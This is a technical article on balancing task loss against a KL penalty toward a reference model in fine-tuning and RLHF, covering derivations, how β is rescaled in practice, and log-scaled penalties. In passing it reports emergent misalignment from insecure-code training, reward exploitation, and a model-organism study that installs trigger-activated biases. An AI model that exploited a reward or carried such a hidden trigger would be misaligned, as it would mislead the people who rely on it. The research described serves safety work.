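# Balancing task loss against a reference-model penalty in fine-tuning

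## The combined loss: task, reference model and penalty weight

Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further, usually on a smaller and narrower body of data. A hospital might fine-tune a general chat model on medical notes, or a laboratory might fine-tune one on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Each update changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks, so learning the new task can disrupt behaviour it learned earlier, such as refusing harmful requests. The damage can extend far beyond the new task. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) describes how training on deliberately insecure code can lead a model to suggest self-harm in reply to an everyday lifestyle question.

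A common precaution is to keep a frozen copy of the earlier model, the reference model, and to penalise the new model for moving away from it. This is reference anchoring. The training objective then has two parts:

total loss = task loss + β × divergence from the reference model

The task loss rewards learning the new task. The divergence measures drift, which is how far the model's output probabilities have moved on some set of prompts. When the penalty weight β (λ in some papers) is 0, training is ordinary fine-tuning, and as β grows without bound, the model stays where it started.

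### The supervised form and the reinforcement learning form

In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example answers. The task loss is the cross-entropy, the average negative log probability that the model gives to each correct next token (a word or piece of a word). Kaczér and colleagues add a penalty equal to λ times the divergence between the next-token probabilities of the model in training and those of the original model, computed on the same training text. LoRA trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, so switching the matrices off gives back the reference model, and the penalty requires only one more pass through the network.

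Li and Hoiem (2016) used an older version of this loss for image recognition in *Learning without Forgetting*. They wanted to add new categories to a classifier whose original training images were no longer available. They recorded the old network's outputs on the new images, then trained on the new-task loss plus a weighted term that kept the outputs close to the recorded ones.

Reinforcement learning has no example answers. The model, now called the policy, writes an answer y to a prompt x, and a reward function scores it. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, subtracted the penalty from the score:

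R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here π is the policy and π_ref the reference model. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own answers, is a KL divergence. Training therefore maximises expected reward minus β times that divergence. The task loss in this form is the negative reward.

### KL divergence and its two directions

For two probability distributions P and Q, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

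KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping P and Q generally changes the value, so we can measure drift with either reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref), or forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π).

Samples for estimating a KL divergence come from the distribution named first. For reverse KL, the fine-tuned model generates text and both models score it; for forward KL, the reference model generates the text. Reinforcement learning usually penalizes reverse KL, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, because the fine-tuned model is already generating answers. In supervised fine-tuning, the text comes from the dataset. Both models' full next-token distributions are available at every position, so a program can compute either direction exactly, and the choice only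 determines which model's probabilities weight the sum.

Suppose that on one prompt the reference model refuses with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1. The two directions then give the following penalties for some possible fine-tuned models.

| Fine-tuned model refuses with probability | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.105 | infinite |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
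| 0.5 | 0.511 | 0.368 |
| 0.01 | 2.22 | 3.82 |
| 0 | 2.30 | infinite |

Reverse KL is bounded here. It reaches its maximum of log(1/0.1) = 2.30 nats for a model that never refuses, and is only about a tenth of a nat for a model that has entirely lost a behaviour the reference model showed one time in ten. Forward KL is infinite in both cases, because the reference model still produces the answer that the new model has dropped. Reverse KL therefore penalises a shift towards previously unlikely answers much more than the loss of answers that were merely uncommon.

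*ARMOR* (2026) tracked both forward and reverse KL while training models into the over-optimisation phase. Raising β reduced the reverse KL drastically, but the forward KL fell much more slowly and stayed disproportionately large. The paper attributes this to reverse KL being mode-seeking. The policy can keep it low by concentrating on some of the reference model's answers and abandoning others. A low reverse KL is therefore weak evidence that the policy has kept the full range of the reference model's answers.

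### The optimum in closed form

The reinforcement learning objective has an exact solution, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines. Fix one prompt. The quantity to maximise is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

subject to the probabilities summing to one. Attach a multiplier ν to that condition, differentiate with respect to π(y), and set the result to zero:

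r(y) − β (log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] + 1) + ν = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all answers. The best policy is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled to add up to one. There is only one such optimum, because the objective is strictly concave in π, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) points out.

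The optimum depends on the reward and β only through their ratio, so multiplying both by ten leaves it unchanged. Adding a constant to every reward also has no effect, because the constant cancels in Z. Whether a β of 0.1 is strong or weak therefore depends on the scale of the reward.

In the two-outcome example, suppose a faulty reward gives 1 for complying and 0 for refusing. With β = 1, the optimal policy refuses with probability 0.77, down from the reference model's 0.9. That probability falls to 0.55 with β = 0.5 and to about 0.0004 with β = 0.1. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that the optimal policy gives nonzero probability to every answer the reference model could give, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse. The theorem holds in all three cases, even though the policy almost never refuses when β = 0.1.

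The formula also assumes that the optimiser can reach any distribution and finds the best one. Ziegler and colleagues tested this on a small model with a known reward. After two million training samples, their policies still received clearly less reward than the estimated optimum at the same KL, and more training closed most of the gap. Actual drift therefore depends on β and on how long and how well the optimiser runs.

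### Penalty and constraint

A penalty increases the loss as the model drifts from the reference model, whereas a constraint limits the drift by minimising the task loss subject to KL ≤ ε, where ε is a chosen number of nats. People often use the two words interchangeably, and Ziegler and colleagues call their penalty a "KL constraint".

There is a real connection between the two. The standard tool for the constrained problem is the Lagrangian,

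task loss + λ (KL − ε), with λ ≥ 0

Once λ is fixed, the term −λε is constant and doesn't affect which model is best, so we are left with the penalised loss with β = λ. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) state in *Position* that if the task loss and the divergence are both convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and a suitable multiplier λ* exists, the solution of the constrained problem also minimises the penalised loss at β = λ*. Each limit on drift then corresponds to some weight. That weight is the rate at which the task loss would fall if the limit were loosened slightly, and it is zero if training would have stayed inside the limit anyway.

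The trouble is that λ* comes out of solving the problem, so nobody has it beforehand. A toy model makes the dependence on the task explicit. Let the policy be a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1, and let the reference have mean 0 and the same variance. The task loss is (μ − m)²/2, which is, up to a constant, the cross-entropy on data drawn from a normal distribution with mean m and variance 1. So m is the distance from the reference to the new task. The KL divergence is μ²/2, in either direction. Minimising

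(μ − m)²/2 + β μ²/2

gives μ = m/(1 + β), and hence a drift of m² / [2(1 + β)²] nats.

| Distance to the task, m | Drift with no penalty (nats) | Drift at β = 1 (nats) | β that gives 0.125 nats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 7 |

With β = 1, the model drifts 0.125 nats when m = 1 and 2 nats when m = 4, which is sixteen times as much. For any m, this weight removes three quarters of the drift the task would have caused without the penalty. Holding drift to ε nats requires β = m/√(2ε) − 1, which means knowing m before training starts.

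The penalty works well in the toy model because the model is convex. Training a neural network is not a convex problem. The reinforcement learning objective is strictly concave in the probabilities π, but training can only change these through the network's weights. Ramirez and colleagues give a small example of how a penalty can fail without convexity. The problem is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, with ε between 0 and 1. The solution is x = arcsin ε. If a penalty replaces the limit, the objective becomes cos x + c sin x. For any c below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, which breaks the limit. For any c above 1, it is at x = 0, which gives up the whole gain in the original objective. No value of c gives the right answer, not even the correct Lagrange multiplier. It is hard to know how often this happens when fine-tuning a language model, because checking would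 require knowing the shape of the trade-off near the limit, which means solving the constrained problem first.

Even without such a jump, finding the weight takes trial and error. Ramirez and colleagues describe a bisection search that took seven full training runs to find an acceptable coefficient for a network allowed to keep at most half its parameters. Coefficients also rarely carry over to another task or architecture. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) made a similar point in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, explaining that an earlier method used a hard limit because one β seldom suits different problems, or even the whole of one run. Their reference was the policy just before the latest update, not a frozen original. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, so they adjusted β during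 some runs.

Ramirez and colleagues also object to penalties on grounds of accountability. Raising a stated limit is a visible decision, but lowering a coefficient relaxes the requirement too and can pass for routine tuning. They allow that a penalty may be the more natural choice for a proxy quantity with no clear threshold. Drift is arguably such a proxy, since a developer wants the model to keep refusing certain requests and has no interest in a low KL for its own sake. A limit of 0.125 nats can be checked, but somebody still has to show which behaviours it protects.

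### Where the practice came from, and its two purposes

The method comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward but is penalised for departing from a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied it to neural networks that generate sequences. They kept a fixed copy of a network trained on data and used reinforcement learning to improve a second one, maximising reward/c minus the KL divergence from the copy, where c plays the role of β. They tested the method on melodies and drug-like molecules, although Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, lists the paper under dialogue agents. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) applied it to dialogue in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, training chat systems on a fixed collection of human conversations. Ziegler and colleagues applied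 the penalty to large pretrained language models the same year. OpenAI later used it to train its InstructGPT models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

Throughout this history, the penalty has served two purposes. The first is to limit the exploitation of a faulty reward. A reward model learns from answers close to those of the reference model, and its scores become unreliable further away, so the penalty keeps the policy where the scores are reliable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives this as its reason for the KL term. The second purpose is to preserve earlier behaviour. This was already an aim of *Sequence Tutor*, which sought to keep what the network had learned from data. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists preserving desirable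 behaviours among the standard reasons for the term.

The penalty can become less necessary for the first purpose while remaining important for the second. When a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, the reward is much harder to exploit, so there is less need for a penalty to prevent exploitation. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) cites several works that report better performance at β = 0. Lambert reports that the penalty is disappearing from recipes for training tool-using agents. According to him, GLM-5's recipe dropped it to speed up improvement, and Kimi K3's uses no reference policy. In his own group's recipe, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the group left it out of the final version. These results don't show whether the penalty is needed for the second purpose, because even a perfect mathematics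 grader doesn't test whether the model still refuses to help with a crime.

For safety training, the relevant purpose is the second one, preservation, which is harder to achieve with a penalty. Limiting reward exploitation only requires the policy to stay in a broad region, whereas preservation requires particular behaviours to survive. The KL term, as Kaczér and colleagues note, does not distinguish between types of behaviour change. An early sign of difficulty appeared in the InstructGPT work, where reinforcement learning worsened the model's scores on two reading-comprehension benchmarks. Raising β cut the reward significantly and never fully restored the scores, while mixing pretraining text into the updates worked better.

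## How the penalty weight is set, and what silently rescales it

The β reported in a paper is often a poor measure of how strongly the penalty acts. Training code may divide the reward by its spread, sum one term over tokens while averaging the other, or stop long before the two terms balance. The effective weight is the penalty added by one more nat of drift after this rescaling, relative to the task loss. It can differ a hundredfold between two runs with the same β.

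### Copied, swept or matched

The easiest way to choose β is to copy a value others have used. *REBEL* (2024) used 0.05 when training models to summarise text with the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO, RLOO and REINFORCE. The training library open-instruct also has a fixed weight of 0.05, according to Lambert. Another common value is 0.1, which appears in reinforcement learning runs in *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), in supervised runs in *How to train your model organism* (2026), and in the usage example in PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.objectives.llm.sft*, a module for supervised fine-tuning.

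A sweep trains the model several times with different weights and keeps the weight that scores best. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) tried four values from 0.1 to 1. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared several penalties and then set the weight to 0 for its other reinforcement learning runs. The penalty had widened the gap between the reward model's scores and those of a "gold" reward model, which stood in for the true objective. The result of a sweep depends on the score used to rank the runs. Ranking by task accuracy alone tends to favour small weights, because accuracy doesn't measure the behaviour the penalty is meant to protect.

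Developers can also choose β to make the two terms similar in numerical size, but a term's size is a poor guide to its influence.

Published choices for reasoning models and agents vary widely. As mentioned earlier, some recipes leave the penalty out, including those in *GLM-5* (2026) and *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which describes the recipe from Lambert's group. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) varies the weight by domain. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that a tiny weight was enough.

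| Source | Date | Training | Penalty weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* | 2022 (history) | Reinforcement learning with a reward model | 0, except in runs testing the penalty |
| *REBEL* | 2024 (history) | Reinforcement learning, summarisation | 0.05 |
| *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* | April 2025 | Reinforcement learning, visual reasoning | As low as 0.0001 |
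| *A Comedy of Estimators* | December 2025 | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 0.1 |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | December 2025 | Reinforcement learning, mixed domains | Varies; weak or 0 for mathematics |
| *GLM-5* | February 2026 | Reinforcement learning, reasoning | 0 |
| Ivison and colleagues | June 2026 | Reinforcement learning, terminal agents | 0, by Lambert's account |
| *How to train your model organism* | October 2026 | Supervised, reverse KL | 0.1 |
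| Zhu and colleagues | October 2026 | Supervised, forward KL | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1 |
| PyTorch | Library | Supervised | Off by default; 0.1 in the example |
| open-instruct | Library | Reinforcement learning | 0.05, by Lambert's account |

The nonzero weights run from 0.0001 to 1, but they are not all in the same units.

### Reward scale and advantage normalisation

As the closed-form optimum implies, a reward ten times larger makes the same β ten times weaker. Many recipes then rescale the reward again.

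Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training reasoning models, samples a group of answers to each prompt. In *DeepSeek-V3.2*, an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. *GLM-5* also divides by the group's standard deviation. This division removes the reward's scale, so multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the advantages.

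Dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards makes the effective penalty weight depend on how hard the prompt is. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and a fraction p of the answers is correct, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing by it scales up the task term but not a penalty added outside the advantage, so a penalty with coefficient β has an effective weight of β√(p(1 − p)) in units of the original reward. With β = 0.1, that is 0.05 when half the answers are correct and 0.017 when one in 32 is. The penalty is weakest, relative to the reward, on prompts that the model almost always fails or almost always solves.

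Other code subtracts the penalty from the reward before computing advantages, which *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes as common. Dividing by the standard deviation then scales both terms equally, so their ratio stays the same. But when every answer to a prompt earns the same reward, the only differences in the group come from the penalty, so the standard deviation is proportional to β, and β cancels. The penalty then has the same strength whether β is 0.1 or 0.0001. Discarding groups with identical rewards before applying the penalty avoids this.

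*Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests multiplying each token's penalty by |A|, the absolute value of its advantage. The penalty pulls the model towards the sampling policy, the recent version of the model that generated the answers, rather than towards a frozen reference. With the |A| factor, a token's best probability lies a fixed distance δ from its old one. Without it, the distance is |A|δ, so the probability of a token with an advantage of 2 can move twenty times as far as that of a token with an advantage of 0.1.

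Removing the factor lowered accuracy and destabilised training on both models in the main ablation. KL and total variation (the absolute difference in probability) penalties also worked better with the factor.

The settings make this result harder to interpret. The main runs used δ = 12.5, although a probability cannot change by more than 1. By the paper's formula, the weighted penalty can therefore change a token's gradient by at most 8%. Without the weighting factor, the penalty can outweigh the reward for tokens whose advantage is below 0.08. The ablation may mostly show that an unscaled penalty outweighs small advantages.

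It is also unclear whether the lesson carries over to reference anchoring. A reference penalty multiplied by |A| would vanish on any prompt where all the answers earn the same reward. That may be fine for stabilising updates, but a developer trying to preserve refusals would want the penalty to keep working on those prompts.

### Tokens, temperature and training time

Summing over tokens in one term and averaging in the other can change the effective penalty weight far more than an ordinary sweep over β. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens, each contributing 2 nats to the task loss and 0.01 nats to the KL. If the code averages both, the task loss is 2 and the KL is 0.01. If it averages the task loss but sums the KL, the KL becomes 2, which makes the penalty 200 times stronger, so a nominal β of 0.05 acts like 10. If it sums the task loss but averages the KL, the same β acts like 0.00025. Averaging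 both terms over the same tokens, or summing both, leaves their ratio unchanged.

PyTorch's module always averages the KL over tokens, but its option `normalize_by_seq_length` affects only the task loss. Switching the option off sums the task loss over tokens, so for 200-token answers the example's coefficient of 0.1 has the same effect as 0.0005 with an averaged task loss. The code also appears to include prompt tokens in the KL average, with their log probabilities set to zero. If the reference log probabilities for those tokens are also zero, a reply that makes up a quarter of the conversation gets a quarter of the intended penalty.

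*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) estimates the KL between 66 pairs of base and fine-tuned models from the likelihoods they gave to 10,000 texts averaging 972 bytes. The median was 0.40 bits per byte, or about 1.1 nats for a four-byte token and 270 nats for a whole text. A β of 0.05 therefore gives a penalty of about 0.055 per token or 13.5 per text. The median KL between a model and its 8-bit version was 0.44 bits per byte, so a developer who compresses the reference model to save memory may be penalising the new model for "drift" before training begins.

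Softmax temperature also rescales the penalty. A language model produces a score, or logit, for each possible token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The logits are first divided by a temperature T, so a higher temperature flattens the distribution. In the earlier example, the reference model refuses with probability 0.9 and the fine-tuned model with probability 0.5, which gives a reverse KL of 0.511 nats. At T = 2, the reference model's probability falls to 0.75 and the fine-tuned model's stays at 0.5. The KL falls to 0.144 nats, so the penalty is less than a third as large even though β is unchanged. At high temperatures the KL shrinks roughly as 1/T², so code that compares the models at a raised temperature needs to multiply the KL by about T² to compensate.

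Learning rate and the number of steps matter because the penalty has no pull at the start. The model is then identical to the reference, which puts the KL at its minimum, where its gradient is zero. In the toy model from the previous section, gradient descent with learning rate η gives, after t steps,

μ = [m/(1 + β)] × [1 − (1 − η(1 + β))^t]

With m = 4 and η = 0.01, the drift is as follows.

| Steps | Drift with no penalty (nats) | Drift at β = 1 (nats) | Reduction |
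| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 17% |
| 100 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 53% |
| 500 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 75% |

Drift stays small in a 20-step run mostly because the run is short. A developer who picks β on such a run and then trains for 500 steps gets nine times as much drift, even though the penalty prevents a larger share of the drift that would otherwise occur.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that the gold score depended only on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, whatever the penalty, so the penalty acted much like early stopping. The paper cautions that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

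Copying a penalty weight from one training method to another also moves it to a very different learning rate. *A Comedy of Estimators* used β = 0.1 with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for 150 steps. In their supervised experiments, Zhu and colleagues used learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning and up to 4 × 10⁻⁴ for LoRA.

### Similar losses can have very different gradients

Setting β so that the two terms have similar values does not necessarily balance their influence on training. The optimiser follows gradients, and the value of a loss is a poor guide to its gradient. For example, adding 100 to the task loss leaves its gradient unchanged. Cross-entropy already contains such a constant, the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove.

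The mismatch appears in the toy model even without such a constant. With m = 4 and β = 3, training settles at μ = 1, where the task loss is 4.5 and the weighted penalty is 1.5, but their gradients are −3 and +3. The two gradients must cancel at any smooth minimum of the combined loss, whatever the sizes of the losses.

Nigam, Amara and colleagues (2026), in *D2ML*, measured both quantities in a network that predicts how well small molecules inhibit certain proteins. The network learned from three stages of laboratory tests at once, with a separate loss for each. In exploratory runs with equal weights, the first stage supplied an average of 82.2% of the total loss between epochs 101 and 200, but only 14.5% of the summed gradient norms in the shared part of the network. Weighting each loss by the inverse of its recent size lowered the first stage's share of the loss to 33.8%, reducing the weight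 of an objective that already supplied a small share of the gradient norms.

These runs used only three initialisations and did not involve a language model, so the percentages will not carry over to fine-tuning, but they show how large the gap can be. Gradient norms are also an imperfect measure because they ignore direction, and two large gradients may affect mostly different weights.

Matching the scales of the loss terms causes another problem when one term is a KL penalty. If the code divides the KL by its recent average and treats that average as a constant when computing gradients, the effective weight is β divided by that average. When the average doubles, the effective weight halves, much as it would if the penalty were the logarithm of the KL. The loss curve would not show this, because the rescaled penalty stays near β however far the model has moved.

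### A sweep in supervised fine-tuning

Zhu and colleagues tested the penalty on new knowledge by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, on questions about news from September 2025 and January 2026, after its training data ended. The model answered 1.5% of the test questions correctly before training and 36.75% after plain fine-tuning. They added to the loss λ times the forward KL from the original model, averaged over the tokens of the correct answer. The model learned about as well with λ = 0.1 as with no penalty, but at 0.3 and above its accuracy fell well below that of plain fine-tuning.

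The useful range for λ, if there is one, therefore seems narrow in this setting. That makes sense for new facts, because the original model gives the correct answers little probability and the penalty acts on those same answers, so it directly opposes the task loss.

Zhu and colleagues compared these runs on new-task accuracy alone, so the sweep measures only how much the penalty hinders learning the new task. Plain fine-tuning lowered the model's score from 58.6% to 36.8% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and from 53.3% to 43.4% on IFEval, which tests instruction following. The sweep does not show whether λ = 0.1 would have prevented any of this decline.

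*How to train your model organism* did measure retention at that weight, though with reverse KL. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw so that they can study it, in this case a bias that appeared only in response to a trigger. Adding the penalty changed the score for retained domain knowledge by +0.015, +0.002 and −0.009 for three biases, all within noise. The penalty also seemed to help install the bias, though the counts are so small that this may be chance. For age, installation succeeded in 3 of 12 configurations with the penalty and 1 of 12 without it. For race, it succeeded in 3 of 6 with the penalty and 1 of 6 without it, and for gender there was no difference.

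The two studies suggest that a weight of 0.1 is weak for a token-averaged supervised penalty, but neither shows that a higher weight would preserve more.

### Why reasoning recipes dropped the reference penalty

When answers can be checked, the penalty is less needed to guard against reward exploitation, but it still slows learning because every gain in reward has to outweigh the penalty for the drift it causes. Mittal and colleagues found that lowering β improved both accuracy and stability on mathematics problems. But their reference model, a sharpened version of the base model, favours short answers, so some of the instability at high β came from the reference.

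Dropping the penalty does not always work. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, runs without it collapsed easily, and a β of 0.0001 prevented this. The paper suggests that the type of task may be responsible. A weight this small can hardly work by changing the optimum, because in the closed-form solution one extra point of reward would still multiply an answer's odds by exp(10,000). Its benefit presumably comes from its effect on individual updates during training.

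Developers have largely replaced the reference-model penalty with limits on how far the model may be from the sampling policy, which generates the answers it trains on. The model and the sampling policy differ because the software that generates answers computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. In asynchronous training, the model may also have changed since it started an answer. Lambert argues that this gap now causes long tool-using runs to fail, rather than distance from the initial model. In his group's runs, instability grew beyond ten assistant turns and was absent below five.

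*GLM-5* compares each sampled token's probability under the two kinds of software and discards the token if the ratio falls outside the range from 1/2 to 2. The report calls this bound β and sets it to 2, but it is not a penalty weight. Ivison and colleagues instead discard tokens according to the absolute difference between the probabilities. The advantage, as Yao and colleagues explain, is that the difference measures how much probability moves. A rise from 0.00001 to 0.001 is a hundredfold change but moves almost no probability, while a fall from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 0.19 with a much smaller change in the ratio.

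Some limit of this kind seems useful. Without one, accuracy dropped during training in three of the six settings Yao and colleagues tested, in one case from 0.25 to 0.17. But these limits do little to preserve the original model, because the sampling policy moves along with the model being trained, so thousands of permitted steps can add up to a large drift.

*GLM-5* reports that successive reinforcement learning stages can degrade earlier skills, and that a separate final stage recovers them. In that stage, the model answers prompts from the earlier stages, and the final checkpoints from those stages act as teachers. Each token's advantage is log(π_teacher/π). Averaged over the model's own answers, this is minus the reverse KL from the teacher. The developers dropped the reference penalty from reasoning training but used the same divergence in this final stage, with several references and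 no competing task reward. Behaviour that those prompts do not exercise gets at best indirect protection.

Some training recipes still use the penalty. Mittal and colleagues list the 2026 recipe for Cursor's Composer 2 among those that use KL-regularised training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* also keeps the reference term, and discards poorly rewarded answers when the model has moved too far from the sampling policy. It trains reasoning, agent tasks and human alignment together to avoid the forgetting that separate stages can cause. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that different domains benefit from different penalty weights, and that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none. But all the domains share the same model parameters, so an update on a mathematics problem without the penalty can still change how the model responds to a harmful request.

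## Taking the logarithm of the penalty

Penalising the logarithm of the KL divergence, instead of the KL itself, removes some of these scaling problems. For example, if code sums the KL over 200 tokens instead of averaging it, the mistake only adds a constant to the loss, because log(200 × KL) = log 200 + log KL, and a constant has no gradient. A logarithm also compresses large values. Under log(1 + KL), divergences of 1, 10 and 100 nats become 0.69, 2.40 and 4.62, so one very divergent answer has much less effect on the loss.

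The drawback is that each further nat of drift adds less to the penalty than the one before. With a penalty of λ log(KL), every doubling of drift adds 0.69λ, so going from 10 nats to 20 increases the penalty by the same amount as going from 0.01 to 0.02.

### The origin in multi-task learning

Log-scaling comes from multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once and the training objective adds up their losses. A driving network, for example, might classify every pixel of an image and also estimate its distance. These losses come in different units, and the one with the largest values can dominate training. Liu, Li and colleagues (2021) mention in *Towards Impartial Multi-Task Learning* that a common source of such differences in scale is whether the cross-entropy is summed or averaged over an image.

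Their solution was to keep every weighted loss close to 1, which means multiplying a loss L by 1/L. Computing 1/L directly made the weights sensitive to outliers and caused severe oscillations, so they made the weight trainable. The resulting method, IMTL-L, replaces each loss with

e^s L − s

where s is an extra trainable number and e^s is the weight. Without the −s term, training could reduce the loss simply by shrinking the weight to zero.

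To find the best s, differentiate with respect to it and set the result to zero:

e^s L − 1 = 0, so e^s = 1/L and s = −log L

The second derivative, e^s L, is positive, so this is a minimum. Substituting it back gives

(1/L) L + log L = 1 + log L

Taking the logarithm of a loss L is the same as giving it a learned weight that always stays at its best value, 1/L. The gradient of log L is the gradient of L divided by L, which confirms this. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2023) prove the equivalence in *Dual-Balancing for Multi-Task Learning* and use the logarithm directly.

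Uncertainty weighting, an older method, leads to the same result. It gives each task a trainable noise level σ and, for losses based on absolute error, minimises L/σ + log σ. Substituting s = −log σ gives the IMTL-L formula. In *Analytical Uncertainty-Based Loss Weighting in Multi-Task Learning*, Kirchdorfer, Elich and colleagues (2024) derive σ = L as the best value. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) points out that with the best σ, any rescaling of a task's loss cancels out.

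### What the multi-task experiments measured

Lin and colleagues tested the logarithm on five datasets covering indoor scenes, streets, object recognition and molecules. Their full method also normalises gradients by rescaling every task's gradient to the same length, and they measured the effect of each part separately. The scores below are the average percentage change in performance compared with training a separate network for each task, so higher is better.

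| Dataset | Equal weights | Logarithm only | Gradient normalisation only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NYUv2 | −1.78 | +0.06 | +0.76 | +1.15 |
| Cityscapes | −2.05 | −0.38 | +0.12 | +0.20 |
| Office-31 | −0.61 | +0.93 | +0.01 | +1.05 |
| Office-Home | −0.92 | −0.73 | −0.78 | +0.17 |
| QM9 | −146.3 | −74.4 | −65.7 | −58.1 |

Taking the logarithm beat equal weights on all five datasets, although the difference on Office-Home is well within the variation between runs. Gradient normalisation alone did better than the logarithm alone on three of the five, which fits the earlier point that the size of a loss is a poor guide to its influence.

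IMTL-L scored −1.92 on NYUv2, slightly worse than equal weights, even though it is equivalent to the logarithm in theory. This is probably because its weight lags behind the best value. In LibMTL, the software library that Lin and colleagues used, s starts at 0, giving a weight of 1, and changes only through gradient steps. Kirchdorfer and colleagues saw a similar lag with uncertainty weighting, where training needed about 100 epochs, a quarter of the run, to recover from a poor starting weight.

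Later work treats the logarithm as one option among several. Dai, Fei and Lu (2023), in *Improvable Gap Balancing for Multi-Task Learning*, argue that some tasks can remain undertrained even after their losses are balanced. They keep the logarithms but multiply each by a further weight. In the simpler of their two methods, this weight is larger for tasks that have made less progress.

Xiao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bilevel Loss Balancing for Multi-Task Learning*, recommend the logarithm when losses differ enormously, as in QM9, where some differed more than a thousandfold. They kept the raw values for 40 classification tasks that all used the same type of loss. In their Cityscapes comparison, a plain sum of logarithms performed 14.1% worse than separate networks, while equal weights performed 22.6% worse and uncertainty weighting 5.9% worse.

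Fixed weights tuned by hand are also competitive. On Cityscapes, Kirchdorfer and colleagues found that IMTL-L was 10.6% worse than separate networks with the SegNet architecture, while fixed weights chosen by a search were only 1.9% worse. With ResNet-50, IMTL-L was 0.7% worse and the fixed weights were 2.1% worse. They also found that the choice of weighting method matters less in larger networks. The logarithm therefore seems to be an easy improvement on equal weights when units differ widely, but it has no consistent advantage over a tuned weight.

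### Why drift is different from a task loss

A task loss L starts high and falls during training, so a weight of 1/L grows as the task improves and keeps a nearly finished task from losing its influence. A reference penalty starts at zero, its minimum, and rises as the model drifts from the reference. The gradient of λ log(KL) is λ/KL times the gradient of KL, so taking the logarithm gives the penalty less weight as the model drifts further.

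Taking the logarithm also solves only half of the units problem in reinforcement learning. Multi-task methods take the logarithm of every loss, but here the task loss is the negative of the reward, which can be below zero and then has no logarithm. If we take the logarithm of only the penalty, λ still has to match the scale of the reward.

The toy model from the first section, where m is the distance to the new task, shows the consequences. With a logarithmic penalty, its total loss is

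(μ − m)²/2 + λ log(μ²/2)

Setting its derivative to zero gives μ² − mμ + 2λ = 0, so

μ = [m ± √(m² − 8λ)] / 2

For m = 4 and λ = 1, the solutions are μ ≈ 0.59, a local maximum, and μ ≈ 3.41, a local minimum. Below 0.59, the loss slopes down towards the reference, where log(KL) goes to minus infinity, so the model gets stuck there. Above 0.59, the loss slopes down towards 3.41, where the penalty restrains the model only weakly and the drift is 5.8 nats, compared with 8 nats without any penalty.

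Adjusting λ cannot make training settle at a small, nonzero drift. The local minimum stays at or above μ = m/2, where the drift is a quarter of its unpenalised value, and disappears when λ exceeds m²/8. For m = 4, no λ can make training settle at a drift between 0 and 2 nats.

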